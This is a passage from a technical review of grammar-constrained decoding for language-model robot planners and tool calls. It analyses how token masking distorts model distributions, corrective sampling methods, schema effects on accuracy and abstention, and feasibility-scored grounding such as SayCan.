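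Suppose the spoon is on the counter this time, and the user asks the robot for something to stir the soup with. The model starts with `Open(` with probability 0.9, because it usually goes on to name a drawer, and with `Pick_up(` with probability 0.1. The grammar contains no drawer. After `Open(`, the model finishes validly 1 percent of the time, always with the microwave. After `Pick_up(`, it finishes validly 90 percent of the time, always with the spoon. (The numbers are invented.)

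| | `Open(Microwave)` | `Pick_up(Spoon)` |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the opening | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a valid ending | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Probability of the whole output | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Probability under masking | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability under conditioning | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The grammar allows both ways of starting the action, so the mask removes nothing at first. After `Open(`, it removes the drawer, which had 99 percent of the probability, and rescales the microwave's 1 percent to 100 percent. Because the model starts with `Open(` nine times out of ten, the robot opens the microwave that often.

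Always taking the most probable allowed token makes this worse. The decoder then outputs the microwave action every time, although the model gives the other valid output, the spoon action, ten times the probability. Beam search that keeps two partial outputs would find the spoon action.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, identified this distortion and gave the name "grammar-aligned decoding" to the task of sampling from the conditioned distribution. (Park and D'Antoni, two of the authors, later worked on GreatGramma.) If u is the prompt plus the text so far, the correct probability of the next token v is

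p(v | u, L) ∝ p(v | u) · h(uv)

Here h(uv) is the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from uv, ends with a valid output. Park and colleagues call it expected future grammaticality. Masking replaces h with 1 wherever it is above zero. If h is the same for every allowed token, it cancels and the two methods agree at that step. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) bounds the distortion at a single step by how widely h varies among the allowed tokens.

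Park and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a grammar for five-digit binary strings that accepts `00000` and all sixteen strings that start with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates that, for a model that gives every string the same probability, conditioning produces `00000` once in 17 outputs, while masking produces it half the time. This happens because the model picks 0 as the first digit half the time, and the grammar then forces the rest. When Park and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, it complied about 90 percent of the time without a constraint and 30 percent of the time with the mask.

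### Feasible mass

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call αₜ the feasible mass and use it to measure how far masking moves the model. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(r‖p) = Σ r(v) · log(r(v)/p(v)), which is zero when r and p are equal and grows as they differ. Write q for the masked distribution at one step. For any distribution r that uses only allowed tokens,

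KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + log(1/α)

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when r equals q. So q is the distribution closest to the model's own among those that avoid the forbidden tokens, and in this sense masking is a projection. Each step adds log(1/α), and Reddy and colleagues call the expected total the projection tax.

In the soup example, the masked distribution's KL divergence from the model's own is log 100, or about 4.6, at the step after `Open(` and about 0.1 at the step after `Pick_up(`. The average under masking is 4.16. By the same algebra, the closest valid distribution over whole outputs is the conditioned one, whose divergence is log(1/Z), or 2.31. Choosing the closest distribution at every step therefore doesn't produce the closest distribution over plans.

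Feasible mass can be low even when masking has not favoured the wrong valid outputs. Reddy and colleagues describe a task whose output is a JSON object with a single answer field. The model tends to begin with an ordinary sentence, so the opening bracket and the field name have low feasible mass. But every valid output begins with those same tokens, so the divisor is the same for all of them, and masking and conditioning agree exactly. Any harm comes from making the model continue from text it would rarely write, which exact conditioning would also do. Reddy and colleagues address this by first placing an unconstrained draft in the context, which makes the required format more probable.

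### Why exact conditioning is impractical

Computing h means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length. Dang and Ermon's backward calculation for diffusion models avoids listing them. The tokens within one diffusion step are independent, so all prefixes that reach the same automaton state have the same chance of a valid ending. In a model that generates text from left to right, each token's probability depends on every earlier token, so two prefixes in the same state can have different values of h. Finding the single most probable valid output is also hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially.

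Rejection sampling is exact. It runs the model without a constraint, discards invalid outputs and keeps the first valid one. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is about ten in the soup example but a million if one output in a million is valid.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking, with h set to 1 for every allowed token, and learns from repeated runs on the same prompt. After each run, it goes back along the path and subtracts the probability that the mask removed. In the soup example, a first run through `Open(` lowers that token's h from 1 to 0.01. In the next run, the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 for `Open(` and 0.1 × 1 for `Pick_up(`, so ASAp chooses `Open(` about 8 percent of the time. Once a run has also gone through `Pick_up(`, that figure settles at the correct value, 9 percent.

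ASAp's estimates never fall below the true h, and every output is valid while they converge to it, but convergence can take many runs. When Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with Mistral-7B, the distribution barely improved on some of them. On one problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples and masking produced 12. On another, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363, because masking happened to favour the most likely answer. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp is slow when there are many possible errors because it has to encounter each kind before it can discount it, which makes it about as slow as rejection sampling. The estimates also apply only to a single prompt, so a robot that plans once for each new scene would gain little.

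### Lookahead with a simpler model

Ctrl-G, which Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) present in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, estimates h with a second model that is simple enough for exact calculation:

p(v | u, L) ∝ p_LM(v | u) · p_HMM(L | uv)

The second model is a hidden Markov model (HMM), which moves between a fixed number of hidden states and emits a token from each. The next state depends only on the current one. Engineers train the HMM once on text sampled from the language model and can then reuse it for any constraint that a finite automaton can express.

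The calculation works backwards from the last position n, as Dang and Ermon's does, but it also keeps track of the hidden state z. Let βₜ(z, s) be the HMM's probability of a valid ending after position t, with the automaton in state s. At position n, β is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. Before that,

βₜ(z, s) = Σ P(z′ | z) · P(v | z′) · βₜ₊₁(z′, δ(s, v))

where the sum runs over all next hidden states z′ and all tokens v. Averaging β over the hidden states that could have produced the text so far gives p_HMM(L | uv). For an automaton with m edges and an HMM with H hidden states, generating n tokens takes time proportional to n · m · H². Combining two constraints can multiply their edges, so detailed rules quickly become expensive.

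An inaccurate HMM doesn't break the guarantee. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the estimate is zero wherever no valid continuation exists, so errors affect only the choice among valid tokens. Suppose the HMM estimates the chances of a valid ending in the soup example at 5 and 80 percent, when they are actually 1 and 90. Ctrl-G then chooses `Open(` 36 percent of the time, which is better than masking's 90 percent but far from the correct 9 percent.

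Zhang and colleagues compare Ctrl-G with the Guidance engine on a sentence that must end with "in the park". Guidance produced disjointed text with the phrase attached to the end, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park". On CommonGen, where a sentence must use given keywords, Ctrl-G with GPT2-large and its predecessor GeLaTo both satisfied every constraint, but Ctrl-G scored 31.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference sentences, and GeLaTo scored 29.0. These results show better fluency in short sentences from a small model, but they don't show better planning.

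### Many partial outputs at once

Sequential Monte Carlo sampling needs no second model. It runs several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel under the mask. Whenever the mask removes probability for a particle, the method multiplies that particle's weight by αₜ, which cancels the unwanted division in the masking formula. Occasionally it resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

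With ten particles in the soup example, nine on average start with `Open(` and one with `Pick_up(`. After the next step, each `Open(` particle has a weight of 0.01 and the `Pick_up(` particle has a weight of 0.9. Resampling therefore picks `Open(` with probability 0.09/0.99, or 9 percent, which matches conditioning. But in 35 percent of runs (0.9¹⁰), all ten particles start with `Open(`, and reweighting cannot recover the option of picking up the spoon. Every output is valid with any number of particles, but the distribution is only guaranteed to be correct as the number of particles approaches infinity.

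Zhang and colleagues object in the Ctrl-G paper that such methods often have high variance and no guaranteed rate of convergence. Princis and colleagues (2025) write in *TreeCoder* that the particles run well in parallel on graphics processors but need more memory. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a related method, repeatedly rewrites part of a finished output and can converge quickly on structured tasks.

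### Training under the grammar

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) moves the extra computation from each request to a training stage. For each training input, the model samples three outputs under the mask, and beam search adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then gives each output two scores, both computed without the mask. The direct reward measures how probable the output is given the input, and the reverse reward measures how well the frozen model can reconstruct the input from the output. Training needs no correct answers. It makes outputs that score above the others in their group more probable, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

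The mask stays on after training, so the output is still well-formed. GrammarRL training deliberately changes the model's preferences, so reproducing the original distribution is not a goal. Tuccio and colleagues compared GrammarRL with methods that work at generation time, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The tasks included translating English into sign-language glosses (written labels for signs), scored by BLEU, and finding names in text, scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. Both scores run from 0 to 1 here.

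| Method | Generation cost | Glosses | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, most probable token | 1× | 0.339 | 0.434 |
| Masking with beam search | about 3× | 0.380 | 0.586 |
| Importance sampling | about 10× | 0.302 | 0.511 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | about 10× | 0.236 | 0.578 |
| GrammarRL | 1×, plus training | 0.554 | 0.577 |

Importance sampling weights finished outputs instead of partial ones. It did best on a third task, classifying scientific abstracts, scoring 0.442 against GrammarRL's 0.400. The comparison does not isolate the effect of correcting for masking, because Tuccio and colleagues also used extra scores in both sampling methods, such as a check that the output was faithful to the input.

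Across three tasks and three model sizes, GrammarRL improved on plain masking by 9.8 points on average. Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. With the 8-billion-parameter model, beam search without training found names better than GrammarRL did, scoring 0.857 against 0.787. Training may be expensive, and Tuccio and colleagues say that each new grammar requires a new training run. That would rule out using GrammarRL with a grammar that lists whatever objects the robot can currently see.

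### When the distortion is small

Masking differs little from conditioning on prompts where the model already writes valid output almost every time. Neither method lowers the probability of any valid output, because Z and every αₜ are at most 1. The two resulting distributions therefore overlap by at least Z, the original probability of all valid outputs combined. For any event, such as the robot opening the microwave, their probabilities differ by at most 1 − Z. If the model writes valid output 99 percent of the time for a given prompt, the difference is at most one percentage point.

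The bound depends on the probability that the whole output is valid. A model that puts 99 percent of its probability on allowed tokens at each step produces a valid 100-token plan only about 37 percent of the time. The bound then permits a large difference, though the actual difference may be small. Z also varies between prompts, so it can be high on average but low for a request where the model puts most of its probability on an object the grammar doesn't include. Even a difference of one percentage point matters for a rare hazard, because it could raise the hazard's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000.

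Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, looked for the point at which the effect becomes visible. Small Qwen3 models had to choose one of ten tools or none, and Lee measured how much probability the mask removed at the first token. Below about 0.48 (interval 0.32 to 0.52), this amount did not predict how much the constraint reduced accuracy on an item, but above it the reduction grew steeply. This supports the objection for a single short choice where the model already favours the allowed answers. Lee suggests that correcting the distribution would help mainly above the threshold, but did not test this. A threshold for one choice is also weak evidence about a plan in which many small losses accumulate.

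### Preferences include mistakes

Conditioning is not always the better target. Suppose the model prefers an eight-action plan to `Decline()` by 0.8 to 0.2, but has a 20 percent chance of a harmless formatting slip in each action. When it attempts the plan, it writes all eight actions without a slip 17 percent of the time, whereas it always writes `Decline()` correctly. Conditioning therefore declines about 60 percent of the time, because the longer plan has more chances for a slip. Masking repairs the slips and keeps the original preference of 0.8 to 0.2. In the soup example, however, masking changed the action itself by replacing a drawer with a microwave. Neither formula distinguishes a misspelt action from a different one.

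A closer match to the model's probabilities also does not guarantee a correct answer. When Tuccio and colleagues trained the smallest model with the direct reward alone, its score on classifying abstracts fell from 0.384 to 0.288. They found that maximising probability alone tends to favour generic outputs that discard information from the input. Reddy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between feasible mass and correctness. Even so, choosing among five drafts by majority vote beat choosing by feasible mass, by 50.0 to 47.0 percent with one model and 39.4 to 35.2 percent with another.

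Even perfect conditioning preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid outputs. Suppose the model is asked to heat the potato and assigns a probability of 0.4 to the plan that leaves the spoon in the microwave, 0.1 to the plan that removes it, and 0.5 to malformed text that the robot cannot run. After conditioning, the two plans have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The unsafe plan is still four times as likely as the safe one, and the robot now runs it twice as often because the model no longer produces malformed text.

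## Valid calls with wrong content, and the option to decline

A mask turns text that a robot could not run into a plan that it can run, even if the plan is bad. Tests of tool calls therefore have to measure separately whether a call is well-formed and whether it names the right function with the right values. Some requests have no right call, so tests should also measure how often the model declines them.

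### A 30-minute meeting booked for 180

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn meeting requests into calendar calls that each needed a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. Ray ran 200 requests with only a prompt asking for JSON and 200 with constrained decoding that enforced a schema for the same object. All 400 outputs matched the schema, but the share of correct calls was 91.5 percent (95 percent interval 87.5 to 95.0) with the prompt alone and 48.0 percent (41.0 to 55.0) with the enforced schema.

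In one failure, the user wanted a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The constrained output had the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. A calendar program would accept the call and block out three hours. A tighter schema would not have helped much, because a rule that meetings last between 5 and 240 minutes also allows 180. Of the 104 failures under the schema, 102 had only a wrong duration, and the other two also had a wrong topic.

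Ray's main experiment gave three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters 1,000 generated problems each, including arithmetic, logic and object tracking. The enforced schema had room only for the answer. Compared with a prompt that asked for JSON, enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5 to 100 percent but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7 to 11.0 percent. Outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5 to 88.9 percent. The receiving program can detect malformed output and retry, but a valid call with the wrong number in it would not trigger a retry. Enforcing the schema did improve the accuracy of SmolLM2-1.7B, because that model wrote so much malformed JSON without the constraint.

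### Errors a mask can repair

Whether a mask improves a call depends on what was wrong with it. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Between 78.6 and 100 percent of a model's outputs matched the schema without a constraint, and all of them did with either Outlines or XGrammar.

On a receipt task, two models read the prices correctly but wrote them as text, such as `"4.98"`, where the schema required a number. When the mask blocked the quotation mark, the models wrote `4.98`, and their content scores rose from 0 to 1.

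Another task required two calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search, with or without a mask. The schema required at least one call, so the incomplete answer was valid. A schema that required two calls would have forced a second one, but not necessarily a useful one. On the same task, Llama-3.2-1B with XGrammar made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still got full marks because the scoring checked only that the required parameters were present.

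A little arithmetic covers these cases. Let a be the share of outputs that are correct without a mask, f the share that are malformed, and r the share of those malformed outputs that turn out correct once the mask is on. If the mask leaves the other outputs alone, accuracy with the mask is

a′ = a + f · r

The gain cannot exceed f, and it is zero if the model never makes formatting errors. Results from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that compares a model's function calls with reference calls, are consistent with this. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on version 4 of the benchmark, with 40 single-function items in each of five runs. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema did not change their accuracy, while Qwen3-8B gained 5.5 points.

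Dang and Ermon saw larger gains with their constrained diffusion models on BFCL-Live. They tested calls in both Python and JSON, and database queries from the Spider collection. The last column of the table, r, is calculated from the other figures.

| Model and task | Malformed without the mask | Correct, without → with the mask | Repaired outputs that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BFCL v4 | 0% | 55.5% → 55.5% | none to repair |
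| Qwen3-8B, BFCL v4 | 15.5% | 52.0% → 57.5% | 35% |
| Dream-7B, BFCL-Live, JSON | 13.3% | 63.9% → 71.5% | 57% |
| Dream-7B, BFCL-Live, Python | 64.0% | 22.4% → 69.7% | 74% |
| Dream-7B, database queries | 27.8% | 52.7% → 53.0% | 1% |

The values of r for Dream-7B are rough, because Dang and Ermon's method also changes the order in which the model fills in positions, which accounts for about 2 of the 7.6 points gained on JSON calls. Even so, the two BFCL-Live rows support their reading that the model often chose the right function but failed to write a valid call. In the database row, by contrast, more than a quarter of the queries broke the grammar, yet enforcing it hardly changed how many returned the right result. Most of the queries that broke the grammar were probably wrong in substance too, or already ran correctly even though the grammar did not cover them.

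The errors that remain under constrained decoding are in the content of the calls. On BFCL-Live, 28.5 percent of Dream-7B's constrained JSON calls still failed to match the reference, even though each conformed to the schema of an available function.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

By this arithmetic, Ray's calendar result should not have happened. All 200 outputs were valid without the mask, so f was zero and the mask had nothing to repair. It should not have damaged anything either. If a decoder always picks the most probable token and the grammar accepts the resulting text, every token in it was allowed, so an exact mask leaves the text unchanged. With random sampling, the bound from the previous section limits the change in accuracy to the probability of invalid output, which is probably below 1.5 percent after 200 valid outputs in a row.

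A drop of 43.5 points therefore needs another cause. The two prompts may have differed, or the engine may have enforced a field order or spacing that the schema leaves open, forcing the model to produce text it would otherwise have been unlikely to generate. The errors were also concentrated in a single field, which suggests a quirk of this set-up. The experiment still shows that a system can pass every validity check and get half its calls wrong, but it does not show that masking generally causes a drop this large.

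Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, turn the same reasoning into a proof. They hold fixed the prompt and any reasoning the model has already written, and assume that the correct answer is a single string that the grammar accepts. Masking never lowers the probability of a valid output, so the probability of the correct answer cannot fall, and it rises if the mask removes any tokens at any step in generating that answer.

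The proof applies only when the answer alone is constrained. Nguyen and colleagues show that constraining the reasoning as well can raise or lower accuracy. The same proof implies that constraining the answer cannot lower the probability of any wrong but valid answer. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time, wrong in valid form 10 percent of the time and malformed the other 30 percent. If a mask turns a third of the malformed outputs into correct calls and the rest into valid but wrong ones, accuracy rises to 70 percent, but the share of wrong calls that a machine will carry out triples to 30 percent.

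Measuring how much of the loss comes from the mask requires comparing three conditions: free text, a prompt that asks for a format, and the same prompt with the mask switched on. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) made this comparison in *The Format Tax*, using six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. On average, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and enforcing it with the mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a significant effect, 36 showed it with the prompt alone.

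Verma found the opposite. On 200 school mathematics problems, asking for JSON raised or lowered accuracy by a few points. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B, 4.4 with gpt-oss-20b (a noisy figure) and 25.3 with Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 80.5 to 55.2 percent.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because an average of 1.6 points is compatible with large losses in particular models. In Lee and colleagues' own results, SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points on mathematics when the prompt asked for JSON and 22.8 when the decoder enforced it. GPT-5.4-nano, a closed model, lost 2.7 points on mathematics when asked for XML and 59.4 when a grammar enforced it. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The previous version of the model did not have this problem with the same grammar.

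Differences in scoring explain some of the remaining disagreement about whether masks help. When an output did not parse, Lee and colleagues searched the text for the answer and gave credit if it was right. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 percent in their tests, but this could add little to the score because right answers in broken JSON already counted. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer they cannot extract as wrong. An output that a robot's controller cannot parse is also a failure in effect, so the mask's repairs are useful for robots. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their results to function calling, where a constraint determines which answers the model can give as well as how it writes them.

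### Abstention

Abstention, or declining when that is the right answer, is a separate ability from writing good calls. Verma found that on the part of BFCL where no available function fits the request, Qwen3-8B declined 91.5 percent of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 79.0 percent and Mistral-7B 46.0 percent. On requests that did need a call, the three models scored within four points of each other without constrained decoding.

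Lee, a different researcher from the Lee of *The Format Tax*, tested how a mask affects this ability. The test used Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and 200 pairs of items from a benchmark called MetaTool. Both items in a pair contain the same user request and a list of ten tools. In one item the right tool is on the list. In the other it is missing, and the right answer is "None". Lee ran every item in English and Korean under three conditions with identical prompts:

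- In the free condition, the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- In the short condition, generation stopped at the end of the first line.
- In the constrained condition, generation also stopped there, and a mask allowed only the ten tool names and "None".

A grammar determines both which tokens the model may write and where the answer ends. The short condition is needed to separate these effects, because comparing only the free and constrained conditions would attribute both to the mask. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

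| Model and language | Abstention: stopping early | Abstention: adding the mask | Abstention: both | Choosing the right tool: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

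Although "None" was always available, the total effect on abstention was clearly negative in four of the six cases and clearly positive in none of them. In the second row, stopping early lowered abstention by 20 points and the mask raised it by almost as much, so a comparison of only two conditions would have shown almost no effect.

Lee found that, across the experiment, the mask turned 698 wrong answers into correct abstentions. In 545 of these cases, the short output had contained no readable answer. In none of the 698 had the model made the right decision but lost the point because of the scoring rule. Lee concludes that the mask makes unreadable output readable but does not improve the model's judgement. The mask also makes the model more inclined to name a tool than free text does.

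Whether the gain in choosing tools outweighs the loss depends on what share of requests have no suitable tool. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model in English, the constraint lowers overall accuracy once that share exceeds about 30 percent (11.2 / (11.2 + 26.5)). This calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but for a robot, doing something nobody asked for may be worse than wrongly declining.

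A made-up kitchen example shows how a mask can suppress abstention without removing the option. The user asks the robot to water the plants, but the grammar has no plants or watering can. The model begins with "The robot cannot" with probability 0.45, `Decline()` with probability 0.25 and `Pick_up(` with probability 0.30. The two refusals total 0.70, but most of that is on a sentence that is invalid under the grammar. Once the mask removes that sentence, `Pick_up(` is the most probable token left, and the robot picks something up. Conditioning on well-formed output would not correct this, because a refusal in prose also counts as malformed. Lee did not test this explanation, though it would fit the finding that accuracy suffers most on items where the mask removes a large share of the first token's probability.

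Some features of the test limit what it shows. The prompts for items without a suitable tool included two worked examples answered "None", which probably raised abstention in all three conditions. All the results come from one model family and one inference program. Lee had predicted that the constraint would break more abstentions in Korean than in English, but the data did not support this.

### Grammars that leave out the right answer

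In Lee's experiment, the mask made abstention less likely. A grammar that lists ten tools but omits "None" makes abstention impossible. Nguyen and colleagues' proof does not apply to such a grammar because it assumes that the grammar accepts the correct answer.

Conversely, a schema for the final answer can block the tool calls that the model needs first. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026, *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*) noticed this in a business system that looked up companies and markets before writing a structured report. They then tested six open models of 20 to 397 billion parameters and one closed model, GPT-5.4-mini, on tasks that required outside information. With tools available and no schema, every model called a tool in every session. Adding a JSON schema for the answer made the open models stop calling tools entirely, but GPT-5.4-mini still called one in every session.

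This happens because Qwen models open a tool call with a tag that starts with an angle bracket, while a JSON object starts with a brace, so a mask compiled from the schema rules out the tag at the first token. Setting the interface to require a tool call made no difference. Fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples didn't help either, because the mask sets the tag's probability to zero no matter how likely training makes it.

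The reports still matched the schema, and some looked plausible. A monitoring system that counted valid outputs would have detected no problem. One model returned empty lists, and another filled the field for a buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results". Others set a field called `need_search` to true, the closest thing to a search that the schema allowed.

Li and colleagues ran only five rounds per model and condition. Zero calls in five rounds alone is compatible with a true rate as high as 45 percent, so the mechanism is much stronger evidence for a rate of zero than the sample is. They traced the mechanism only for the Qwen format and one serving program, but a mask would block tool calls in any format the grammar doesn't allow.

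### Remedies

If a grammar excludes the right answer, the engineer has to add it or apply the grammar later. Li and colleagues applied the grammar later. In the first pass, the model calls tools without a schema. In the second, it can no longer call tools and writes the report under the schema, with the tool results in its context. Tool use rose from 0 to 100 percent of sessions and every report still matched the schema, but the method requires an extra model call and a longer prompt. A grammar that allowed either a tool call or the final answer should also work, without the second pass.

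Adding "None" or `Decline()` to the grammar is likewise necessary, but Lee's results show that it isn't sufficient. Abstention fell even though Lee's prompts told the model exactly how to write a refusal, which should help by putting less probability on sentences the mask will remove.

For tasks with a definite answer, the strongest evidence is for letting the model reason before the constraint begins. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In one, the model answered in plain text and a second call put the answer into the required format. This significantly improved accuracy over single-pass formatting in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. In the other, the model wrote hidden reasoning before its formatted output. The average gain was larger, at 9.2 points, but accuracy fell in 11 combinations.

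The second call in the first version can use a mask. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a task where the model joins the last letters of several names. Six Qwen models reasoned freely, and a second model extracted the answer from the same reasoning with and without a constraint. The constraint raised accuracy for all six, by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a single-pass version, in which the model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token that switches the mask on.

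Reddy and colleagues' draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the drafting method from the previous section, works in a similar way. The model writes a draft without the mask, then writes the final output under the mask with the draft in its context. With a 1-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of school mathematics problems answered correctly in the required structure from 15.2 to 39.0 percent. Part of that gain probably comes from the draft giving the model room to work the problem out, which would help even without a mask.

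Writing an unconstrained draft first does not ensure that the content is right. Chavan suggests that such a draft would restore the missing email call, but Qwen3-0.6B also omitted that call when it wrote without a mask, so its draft might omit it too. If the draft is wrong, the second pass puts the mistake into a valid form. The final output is also not guaranteed to follow the draft. For example, a robot could write that it cannot hold a spoon and then produce a plan that picks one up.

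Ray also recommends reasoning first and constraining late, but the calendar experiment does not test this order. In the condition Ray calls delayed packaging, a program put the calls from the prompt-only condition into the required format, so the two conditions were bound to have the same score, 91.5 percent.

None of these experiments measured whether letting the model reason first makes it abstain again when it should. It plausibly would, because a refusal in the draft should make `Decline()` more likely in the second pass, if the grammar includes it.

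### Larger models

Ray, Chavan and Lee each published single-author preprints testing models of at most 4 billion parameters. People choose models of that size for phones and robots that cannot rely on a network connection, so the results matter there, but they are weak evidence about the much larger models behind most commercial agents.

Effects caused by the mask itself occur at any model size. Li and colleagues saw tool calls disappear in models with 20 billion and 397 billion parameters. Tool calls did not disappear in GPT-5.4-mini, probably because its provider applies the schema only to the final answer and handles tool calls separately.

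Accuracy loss seems to depend more on the model. Lee and colleagues found that three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format, and that the first two also lost none when the provider enforced JSON. Open models with 32 billion parameters still lost accuracy, so size alone does not explain the difference. Training for structured output may explain it, but the providers have not published enough to tell.

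The evidence on abstention covers only small models. Lee's 4-billion-parameter model lost 8.8 points in English and gained an insignificant 1.5 in Korean. Its English result was much better than those of the two smaller models, but three models from one family are too few to establish a trend. Verma's figures for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters do not extend the comparison, because they give one abstention rate per model rather than separate rates with and without the constraint.

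## Grounding by feasibility scores and execution feedback

Environment grounding is supposed to supply what a fixed grammar lacks, which is information about the current state of the kitchen and the robot. Researchers use the word for several techniques:

- Matching replaces each step the model writes with the closest entry on a list of actions the environment supports.
- Scoring weights each candidate action by an estimate of how likely it is to succeed in the current state.
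- Feedback adds a description of what happened after each action to the model's prompt.
- An explicit state model lets a program check preconditions before anything moves, and is the subject of the next section.

### Matching text to available actions

Huang and colleagues built their matching planner for VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 kinds of action. Combining these with the objects they apply to gave a list of 47,522 steps. A planning model, such as GPT-3, writes several candidates for the next step in ordinary English. A second language model turns every candidate and every listed step into a vector, and the program picks the pair of candidate â and listed step a with the highest value of

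C(â, a) + β · P(â)

C is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, P is the mean log probability that the planning model gave the candidate's tokens, and β is a weight. The program adds the listed step to the prompt in place of the original wording, so the model continues from an action that the environment supports.

On 88 tasks, matching and a better-chosen example in the prompt raised the executability of GPT-3's plans from 7.8 to 73.1 percent. But human judges rated 66.1 percent of the new plans correct, down from 77.9 percent. Some steps, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", had no good match, and some plans stopped too early. VirtualHome's restrictions caused part of the loss, since the judges accepted only 70.1 percent of the plans that people wrote within them.

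Every matched step is a command that the simulator can parse, so the remaining failures probably came from unmet preconditions. The model received no observations, so matching, like a fixed grammar, could not rule out these failures.

A model can also score high on executability with plans that don't address the task. Without matching, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 39.4 percent, five times as high as GPT-3, mostly by repeating the example plan in its prompt.

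### SayCan's product rule

SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) present in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, does take the current state into account. The robot has a set of skills, each with a controller and a short label such as "pick up the sponge". Given an instruction i and a state s, SayCan chooses the skill π, with label ℓ, that maximises

p(ℓ | i) · p(c | s, ℓ)

The program scores each skill by multiplying the language model's probability that the skill's label is the right next step by the estimated probability that the robot will complete the skill from the current state. It runs the highest-scoring skill, appends its label to the prompt, and repeats the calculation until "done" scores highest.

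Ahn and colleagues interpret the product as the probability that the skill makes progress on the instruction. This assumes that a skill makes progress with probability p(ℓ | i) if it succeeds and makes none if it fails.

For picking up objects, the second factor is a value function's estimate of the chance of success, based on the robot's camera image. The value function is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. In an example on the project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, this estimate changes the decision. The language model scores "pick up the sponge" higher than "find a sponge", but no sponge is within reach, so the robot selects "find a sponge".

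Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, using the 540-billion-parameter language model PaLM. In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84 percent of the instructions, and the robot carried out 74 percent. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81 and 60 percent. Without the value functions, planning success in the mock kitchen fell from 84 to 67 percent. The largest drop, from 64 to 18 percent, was on 11 instructions that depended on the current state, such as putting a can on the counter when the task was already partly complete. PaLM is long out of date, so these results are better evidence that scoring helps than of how well robots plan today.

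*ConceptBot* (2025), a planner, keeps the product but estimates the first factor by asking the language model the same question several times and counting how often it returns each action. This should also work with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities.

### When the less feasible action wins

Suppose the robot has to heat the potato, but `Plate_1` is now at the back of the counter behind a row of jars. The language model gives `Pick_up(Plate_1)` a probability of 0.8 and `Open(Microwave)` a probability of 0.1 (invented numbers, as are the feasibility scores):

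| Action | Language model | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Pick_up(Plate_1)` | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| `Open(Microwave)` | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

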